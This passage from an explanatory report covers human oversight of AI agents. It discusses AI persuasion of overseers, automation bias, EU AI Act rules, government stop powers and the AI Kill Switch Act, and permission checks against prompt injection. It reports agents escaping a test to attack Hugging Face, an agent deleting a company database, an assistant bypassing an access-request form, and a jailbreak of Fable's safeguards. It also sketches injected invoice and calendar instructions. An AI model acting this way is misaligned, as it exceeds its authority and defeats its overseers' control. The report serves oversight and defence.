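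The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

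There are reasons to expect a smaller effect on the supervisor. The participants were unfamiliar with the issue's consequences, and there is no delivery record to check a policy opinion against. The AI systems' persuasive advantage over humans was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that gives the supervisor little protection, because she has to be persuaded only until she clicks to approve. None of the experiments tested overseers, so they show that an AI system can be very persuasive, but not how often it would talk a responsible expert into a harmful approval.

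The volume finding suggests limiting the length of an agent's justification as a precaution, or showing the supervisor the underlying records instead. Anthropic went further with its automated checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier tool calls, the checker did worse on a test set of dangerous actions.

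### Refusing, and refusing in time

Even a supervisor who has reached the right conclusion may not be free to act on it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives examples. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management's targets rewarded issuing more of them.

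The best experimental evidence comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran field experiments on fairness with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some of them received recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The EDPS reports that they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the discriminatory ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. The accounts supervisor may hesitate for a similar reason if her manager complains whenever a supplier is paid late.

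Intervening in time is hardest when a person monitors a system that keeps running. Supervisors of automation that rarely fails may struggle to identify the source of a failure and choose a response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Software agents can finish an action before a person could plausibly react, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

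An approval gate makes the agent wait for a reviewer's decision, so nobody has to interrupt it in time. The reviewer is still under time pressure, though, because requests queue up. Checking the work afterwards takes less effort, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review misses some kinds of error and that an agent's mistakes can be irreversible, so supervision has to happen while the agent runs. The reviewer's decision also has no effect unless the system that carries out the action, such as a payment service, can tell it from a forged approval.

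### What Article 14 asks, and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act makes some of these steps legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and health care. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not be in this category. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

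Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find several questions unsettled, including who should prevent automation bias. The duty about awareness falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, fatigue and accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty, though the text does not state one.

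It is also unclear whether making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. A provider could add a warning to the manual and treat its duty as met. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. Too much correction also does harm, because overseers who learn to distrust the system will reject sound outputs.

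An overseer's bias is also hard to prove. A single bad approval could be an ordinary mistake, so showing bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check timestamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention. Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The ratio of 75% fails its provider's fairness test, which requires at least 80%, but EU discrimination law may assess the case differently.

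They also describe a gap in the Act's scope. A provider may decide for itself that a system is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The duty to counter automation bias then doesn't apply, even though the exemption relies on that review being sound.

### Does oversight make systems safer or only more acceptable?

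Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that rules require of them. He argued that the rules therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer and avoid responsibility for the algorithm. Green would instead require an agency, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works.

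The EDPS makes a similar case by listing mistaken assumptions, including that overseers will know what to do and that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone. It warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its errors, and may then blame those people when something goes wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers in the field, adds that there is strong evidence that a human presence makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces risk.

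Whether a weak overseer does harm depends on what would happen without her. A supervisor who catches 14% of an invoice agent's bad payments is better than nobody if the company would run the agent anyway. But if the company runs the agent only because she is there, her presence has led to the bad payments she misses, the other 86%. Green's argument is strongest in this second case.

In-Mind also asks how a doctor who is right 80% of the time could reliably correct a system that is right 90% of the time. But the supervisor can help without reading invoices better than the agent if she knows something it doesn't, for example that no goods have arrived.

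The main reply to the critics is to measure overseers' performance and improve their conditions. In airport-style X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and tells the operator whether she caught them. Planting forged payment requests could do the same for the supervisor, reminding her that forgeries exist and replacing the assumed 70% catch rate with a measured one. If the true rate were 70%, a hundred planted requests would measure it to within about nine percentage points either way. The result would apply only to the kinds of fraud planted, and the tests would have to continue because alertness may fade quickly.

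Asking for fewer approvals helps only if the supervisor uses the extra time to review the remaining requests more carefully. Suppose fixed rules settle 360 routine requests a day and leave her 40, including all the harmful ones. If she still catches 70% of the harmful requests, one gets through every four days. But she now has 12 minutes for each request instead of 72 seconds, and if that raises her catch rate to 95%, one gets through every 25 days. More time may not have that effect, as *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure and automation bias is mixed.

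Handing routine approvals to an AI checker also has risks. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its checker let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company could add a second reviewer for the largest payments. If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%, and one harmful action gets through about every 14 days. Independence is difficult to achieve. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer confirm the first one's decision and having two reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers. The second arrangement prevents one reviewer from deferring to the other, although both can still defer to the agent.

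The supervisor has authority to refuse a payment only if her manager accepts that some refusals will be mistaken and will delay legitimate payments. Penalising her for those mistakes would teach her to approve. She also needs to keep practising, because she learned to spot bad invoices by processing invoices, and the agent now does that work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise without the autopilot. For the supervisor, that could mean paying a batch of invoices by hand every month.

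## Who may order a stop, and does the order take effect?

The accounts supervisor can stop her company's invoice agent because her employer gave her a stop button and the authority to use it. That authority covers only the company's own systems. If the model behind the agent turned out to be dangerous in itself, stopping it everywhere would take an order from someone with power over every company that runs it. A government might have that power, but it doesn't run the servers, so it would have to rely on the companies to obey its order.

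### Four questions about any stop

Talk of a "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that it is just as much a problem of law and institutions. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine:

- What can someone halt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may halt it, and who can object?
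- What evidence justifies a halt?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists?

Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button, it works at once, and nobody needs expert knowledge to see that a person is in trouble. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

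A chemical plant is harder to stop, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an explosion. The law therefore leaves shutdown to trained operators who follow a set sequence. On a railway, a passenger may see the danger first, but the driver and the controllers have to account for the other trains. An AI agent can combine these difficulties, since several companies each control part of it and a sudden halt can do damage, and it might also act to prevent the stop.

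A supplier who receives the same payment three times from a company's invoice agent may know more about the fault than anyone at the company, but nobody there has to act on her report. Perez found that under almost every AI rule he surveyed, the regulated company supplies the evidence for a stop.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version to develop his categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models first recorded whether AI was central to the harm, a test that removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They also recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible.

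The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents involved no stop and two careless coders would often both record no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand, and the remaining close calls went against his own thesis.

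In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (about 80%), nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it, and the 80% figure is not the chance that a misbehaving AI system will keep running.

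Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

Perez then examined why nobody stopped the system in the 972 incidents. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, because nobody had the legal authority to require it (506 incidents) or nobody had built the technical means (126). The split between these two causes depended heavily on the kind of case.

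| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only returns output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acts with limited supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

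The first four rows divide the 632 incidents by harm, and the last three divide the same incidents by autonomy. For autonomous systems, then, a law that lets someone order a stop would often not be enough, because nobody could carry out the order. The evidence about software agents is thin, since only 6 of the 30 technical gaps in the last row involved them, compared with 15 for vehicles and 8 for robots.

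The large legal share depends on a coding rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the missing element was a duty to take the material down. One could argue instead that it was a reliable way to detect the material. Perez tested the rule's effect by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement, and the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. The test did not cover the many cases in which the models applied the rule without disagreeing. Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 331 were technical gaps (an extreme assumption), the legal share would be 28%.

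Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. This shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake, but five in 24 is not an error rate for the whole study, because he chose hard cases.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In the public version, automatic filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

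Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but they can also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the country. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

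The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but had received only a verbal account, in which someone asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying such a standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The government published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the account of Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

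Access returned in stages, beginning in late June when the government loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass and, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, agreed to security commitments. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it no longer needed an export licence for either model. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

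This was the first known American use of export controls in this way, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours without having its own switch. Customers used Fable over the internet, so Anthropic could cut them off, and Anthropic was subject to American law. The stop therefore depended on a legal order and on the company's choice to obey it. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order on 12 June could have closed Anthropic's service but not recovered the copies.

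The order was also much broader in practice than on paper. It concerned foreigners, but American customers lost access to the models too, because the service had never needed to establish anyone's nationality. An authority can limit a stop to a particular group only if the company can identify which users belong to it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a dedicated power to stop AI systems. It would cover systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned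 at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident is covered if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, or if it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It is also covered if the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing don't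 count.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this. The company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

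The maximum fine is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order rules. A company that barely qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology ($500 million ÷ 365), so either fine could exceed that income. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and $20 million is about 15% of that. Until the Attorney General obtained a court order, such a company might lose less money by defying an emergency order than by obeying it.

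*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawal and the July breach, but the bill as drafted fits neither well. In June the government feared that users would get around Fable's safeguards, while the bill's triggers concern things the system itself has done. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, and the bill exempts red-teaming. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", and the company would have a strong incentive to argue that the breach was part of a test.

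The bill is also slow for an emergency measure. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary could act only after consulting others and deciding that an incident had already happened. In July, Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. A federal order would more realistically be used against a company that refused to stop a system, or against a problem lasting days or weeks.

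On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January.

### Stop powers already in law, and other proposals

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or ending a customer's licence. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but not for halting a model that is already running.

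Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. The organisation using the system controls the button, and no public authority has the power to press it. The European Commission can, however, require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

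Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone this to December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revives parts of the bill, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI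 'kill switch'*, 2026). One idea under consideration would have an independent organisation keep checking that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Such checks would help because a company may not discover that its shutdown procedure is broken until it needs it.

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez.

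| Measure | Who may order or carry out a stop | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | When that person judges it necessary | Enacted; negotiators agreed to postpone its start |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
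| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, or a state agency | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In committee on 26 November |
| California executive order | Nobody yet | Not settled | Feasibility report due 16 November |

South Korea's law looks the strongest of these on paper because an official can demand an emergency shutdown before harm happens. Perez doubts it would work in practice because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body prepares to use it.

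### Objections to a power to stop

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, believes that officials are more likely to misuse such a power than to use it to solve an emergency. He told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that a federal standard could also create a false sense of safety if companies met the government's minimum and did no more. The June withdrawal gives some support to his concern about misuse, because the government stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users without publishing its reasons.

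Supporters of a statute can also cite the June order. The government already had the power to stop a model, and used it under a law written for another purpose. A dedicated law would at least require the government to identify an incident, act in proportion and report to Congress. Anthropic disputed the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

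How much the Kill Switch Act would restrain officials depends on its triggers, and the trigger for loss of control is very broad. Read literally, it might cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, since its operator had not intended the deletion. The main protection against an order to shut down the whole model would then be the requirement that the order be proportionate, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate.

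Judicial review offers limited protection against an order to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US court blocked a six-month government halt to deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Stopping a widely used model also harms people who had nothing to do with the incident. Perez recalls the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a parked oil train caught fire. Firefighters shut down the locomotive that powered its air brakes, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Other systems may likewise depend on an AI model when an order halts it. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary, when writing the general rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require a switch to a backup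 system. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the text does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the damage from the stop itself.

Perez would put part of the burden on the organisations that depend on AI. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, without AI. The company with the invoice agent would need someone who can still pay wages and urgent bills by hand.

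A switch that can halt a model for millions of users is also worth attacking. In 2017 investigators found malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant that targeted the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. An attacker could also forge a stop order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

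Under the Kill Switch Act, each company would keep its own shutdown controls, and the department would have no direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. An intruder at the department therefore could not turn off every model at once, but could still send false orders. The bill does not specify how a company should confirm that an order is genuine. Perez argues that this check has to run outside the agent, so that the agent can neither decide whether a command is valid nor disable the stop.

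The hardest objection concerns models that no single company controls. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model as a service, not to people running their own copies of published weights. The Secretary could consider how a developer releases its weights when deciding which systems to cover, but covering a system would not give its developer control over those copies.

Perez proposes letting a public agency send emergency orders to the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry agents' requests to outside services. None of the forty instruments he surveyed gives an agency this power. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, expire unless the agency renewed it, and state the conditions for starting again. The orders could reach someone running an open model on rented servers in the same country, but not someone running it on their own machines,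 and a foreign host might have no duty to comply. Cooperation across borders has mostly been voluntary. Security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, and one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

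## What does a permission check guarantee about an agent's actions?

A permission check happens before each action an AI system takes, whereas an order to stop the system usually comes after something has gone wrong. Software can check every payment, for example, without waiting for a supervisor or an official. How much the check guarantees depends on what information the software has about a request and whether the request can bypass the software.

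### One payment, from the instruction to the bank

Suppose the accounts supervisor tells the invoice agent to pay Tuesday's bills, including one for £2,300 of paper. The agent never holds the bank credential and instead uses a token, a signed string of data that lists what its holder may do.

| Step | Credential | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor signs in and gives the instruction | Her login | Is this the supervisor? |
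| The company's authorisation server gives the agent a token for the task | The agent's own identity, linked to hers | May she, and may this agent, arrange payments? |
| The agent opens the invoice inbox | The token | Does the token cover this inbox? |
| The agent asks the payment software to pay £2,300 | The token | Is the token genuine and unexpired? Is the supplier on the list? Does the payment fit under the daily cap? |
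| The payment software instructs the bank | The bank credential | Does this credential belong to the company? |

The payment software enforces limits on spending. The bank also makes a check, but this confirms only that the instruction came with the company's credential.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends both main features of this arrangement. An agent acting for someone should have its own identity and attach that person's identity to each request, so that it can do only what both are permitted to do and the logs record both names. If it used her login, nobody could tell its actions from hers. Keeping the bank credential in separate software prevents the agent from leaking it. But Thakker warns that software that attaches a credential to any request an agent makes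 only concentrates the agent's authority. The payment software is useful because it also checks the payee and the amount.

A company can also put the check in other places, and Surapani and colleagues list six, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the action. A guard beside the model can consider the whole task, such as whether the agent has just read an unfamiliar invoice, but it can't check a program that contacts the bank by another route. The bank can refuse an instruction from any route but has no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

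### What follows if the check is correct

If the payment software has no bugs, it guarantees that no payment outside the policy reaches the bank through it. The policy is the set of rules the software applies, here the list of suppliers and the daily cap.

A permission check does not guarantee that the policy is right. If an administrator types a cap of £100,000 instead of £10,000, the software will enforce the wrong cap. It will also let the agent pay a listed supplier for paper that never arrived.

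A permission check covers only one route to an action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly, though no attacker was involved. Even a perfect check on the form would not have prevented this if the assistant also had a credential that let it grant access directly.

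### Least privilege

The main defence against unwanted routes is the principle of least privilege, included in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. For an agent, the company has to choose which tools are available, which arguments each tool accepts, and how much data each tool returns to the model. The invoice agent might be allowed to pay only listed suppliers and read only invoices and orders.

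An administrator can work out what access payroll software needs because it does the same thing every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict, along with questions about delegation and prompt injection. This difficulty makes it tempting to grant broad access in advance. According to Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, the agents in the AISI tests of July 2026 were able to do more than they were meant to have authority to do.

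One alternative is to grant permissions only when a step needs them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, added a procedure for this in its July 2026 revision. An agent starts with a narrow token, and if a tool refuses a request for lack of permission, the agent can ask for a broader one. This limits access only if whoever grants the broader token checks why the agent needs it, because a server that approves every request gradually gives the agent broad access.

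Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues criticise studies of these mechanisms for almost always omitting the rate of wrong refusals, though a mechanism that refuses everything would score perfectly on stopping attacks. Wrong refusals can also weaken security, because staff who find the approved agent too restrictive may set up another one with their own passwords.

### Passing on less authority

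Agents often hand work to other agents. The invoice agent might ask a sub-agent to compare bills with orders, which requires permission to read them but not to make payments. Delegation is safe only if each agent passes on no more authority than it has, a property that Surapani and colleagues call monotonic attenuation.

OAuth, the most common system for delegated access, lets a person authorise a program to use a service without giving the program her password. The program receives a token with an expiry time and a list of scopes, such as permission to send email. Ordinary scopes don't specify which recipients the task involves, how many messages it needs or when the task is finished. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express finer limits, such as permission for one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Another, Token Exchange, lets an agent swap a token for one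 that records both the agent and the person it acts for.

Some tokens let the holder narrow them without contacting the issuer. Macaroons do this with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and calculates a signature *s*₀ = *f*(*k*, identifier). To add the restriction "at most £2,300", the agent calculates *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, restriction) and gives the sub-agent the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The sub-agent can add another restriction in the same way. It cannot remove the £2,300 limit, because it would need *s*₀, which it cannot work out from *s*₁. The payment software has *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has removed a restriction.

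The payment software must also be able to test each restriction. "At most £2,300" is easy to test, but "only for genuine bills" gives no protection unless some program can recognise a genuine bill. Many platforms also don't narrow permissions when one agent calls another. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to Surapani and colleagues, an agent calls another with the permissions of its role, not a narrower version of what the user delegated.

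### A valid credential used for the wrong purpose

Norm Hardy described a well-known failure of delegated authority in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

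An agent that reads email and makes payments is in the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent sends it to the payment service with a valid credential. The service can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that the payment request came from a stranger's email.

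Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the thing requested. In a capability system, a program refers to a file through an unforgeable reference that also carries the right to use it. The user of the compiler would have had to supply such a reference for the billing file, and she couldn't have obtained one. For the invoice agent, the company could issue a separate permission for each expected bill, say £2,300 to the paper supplier's registered account. If a message then asked for payment to a different account, the agent would have no permission that covered it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach throughout.

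### Prompt injection as a failure of authorisation

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, usually described as malicious text that fools a model, as a confused deputy problem. When a company authorises an agent to read invoices, it does not authorise the agent to follow instructions from the suppliers who write them. But the model receives its user's instructions and a supplier's text in the same stream. If it follows instructions in the supplier's text, the supplier is using the company's authority.

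Checking the credential does not detect this because the agent is the same, the token is genuine and unexpired, and the supervisor did ask the agent to pay some bills. The damage depends more on the agent's permissions than on how clever the text is. The same hidden instruction might lead to a misleading summary from an agent that can only read, and a stolen payment from one that can pay.

Filters and training make a model less likely to obey such text, but a fraudster can keep trying, just as with a human reviewer. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable for spelling mistakes, but it is too high for payments. If a defence stops 98% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 50 invoices has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

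Another approach tracks where information came from. Software outside the model labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and blocks an action if untrusted text has influenced it in a forbidden way. A system called CaMeL plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A separate interpreter then carries out those steps, so text in a document cannot add new ones.

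Surapani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation includes a request to send her salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point blocks the assistant from reading the salary record, because the task covers only the calendar. It also blocks the email, because the task did not authorise it and untrusted text prompted it. Neither block depends on recognising the invitation as malicious. If the only check were at the email service, it would have to rely on a valid token and an outside recipient, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through.

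The invoice agent is a harder case because its payments are supposed to depend on text from outsiders. A rule that no untrusted text may influence a payment would stop every payment. Requiring fresh approval for any payment after the agent has read an invoice would send every bill to the supervisor, who would soon approve them without looking. The company can instead take the account number from its own supplier register and require the amount to match an order. An invoice could then influence which bill the agent pays and when, but a hidden instruction could not redirect the money to a new account. This protection depends on the register being accurate, so the agent must not be able to edit it.

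### Forty payments of £490

Suppose the company had limited each payment to £500 but set no daily total. An agent could then make forty payments of £490, a total of £19,600, without breaking the rule. The person who wrote the rule probably meant to prevent large losses, but the software enforces only what she wrote. The payments might also all be for genuine bills, and the amounts alone don't show whether they are.

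The daily cap of £10,000 closes this gap as long as the software keeps the total correctly. Suppose the company has already paid £9,400 and two requests for £490 arrive together. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to £9,890, and the company pays £10,380. The software therefore has to check and update the total in a single step. All routes to the bank also have to share one total, because two agents with separate £10,000 caps can spend £20,000. Even a correctly enforced daily cap permits £50,000 over five working days.

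Limits on spending are easier to check than limits on information because payments can be added up, while no simple running total measures how much someone could work out from several permitted facts. An agent may be allowed to read one supplier's prices and to email another supplier, yet break a rule by sending the first supplier's prices to the second. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and an address book might infer a relationship that none of them records.

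### Seven requirements, and which are met

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorising agents. They rated ten families of mechanism against each requirement, and the table gives the best rating any family received for each requirement. "Complete" means complete within the mechanism's own boundary, which may be narrow.

| Requirement | What it means for the invoice agent | Best rating | What is missing |
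|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The company can trace each payment back to the person who asked for it | Substantial | Tracing across organisations |
| Explicit delegation | A checkable record lists what the agent may do, for whom and until when | Substantial | A way to turn an ordinary sentence into such a record |
| Monotonic attenuation | A sub-agent never has more authority than the agent that called it | Complete | A way to prove this to a service that uses different terms |
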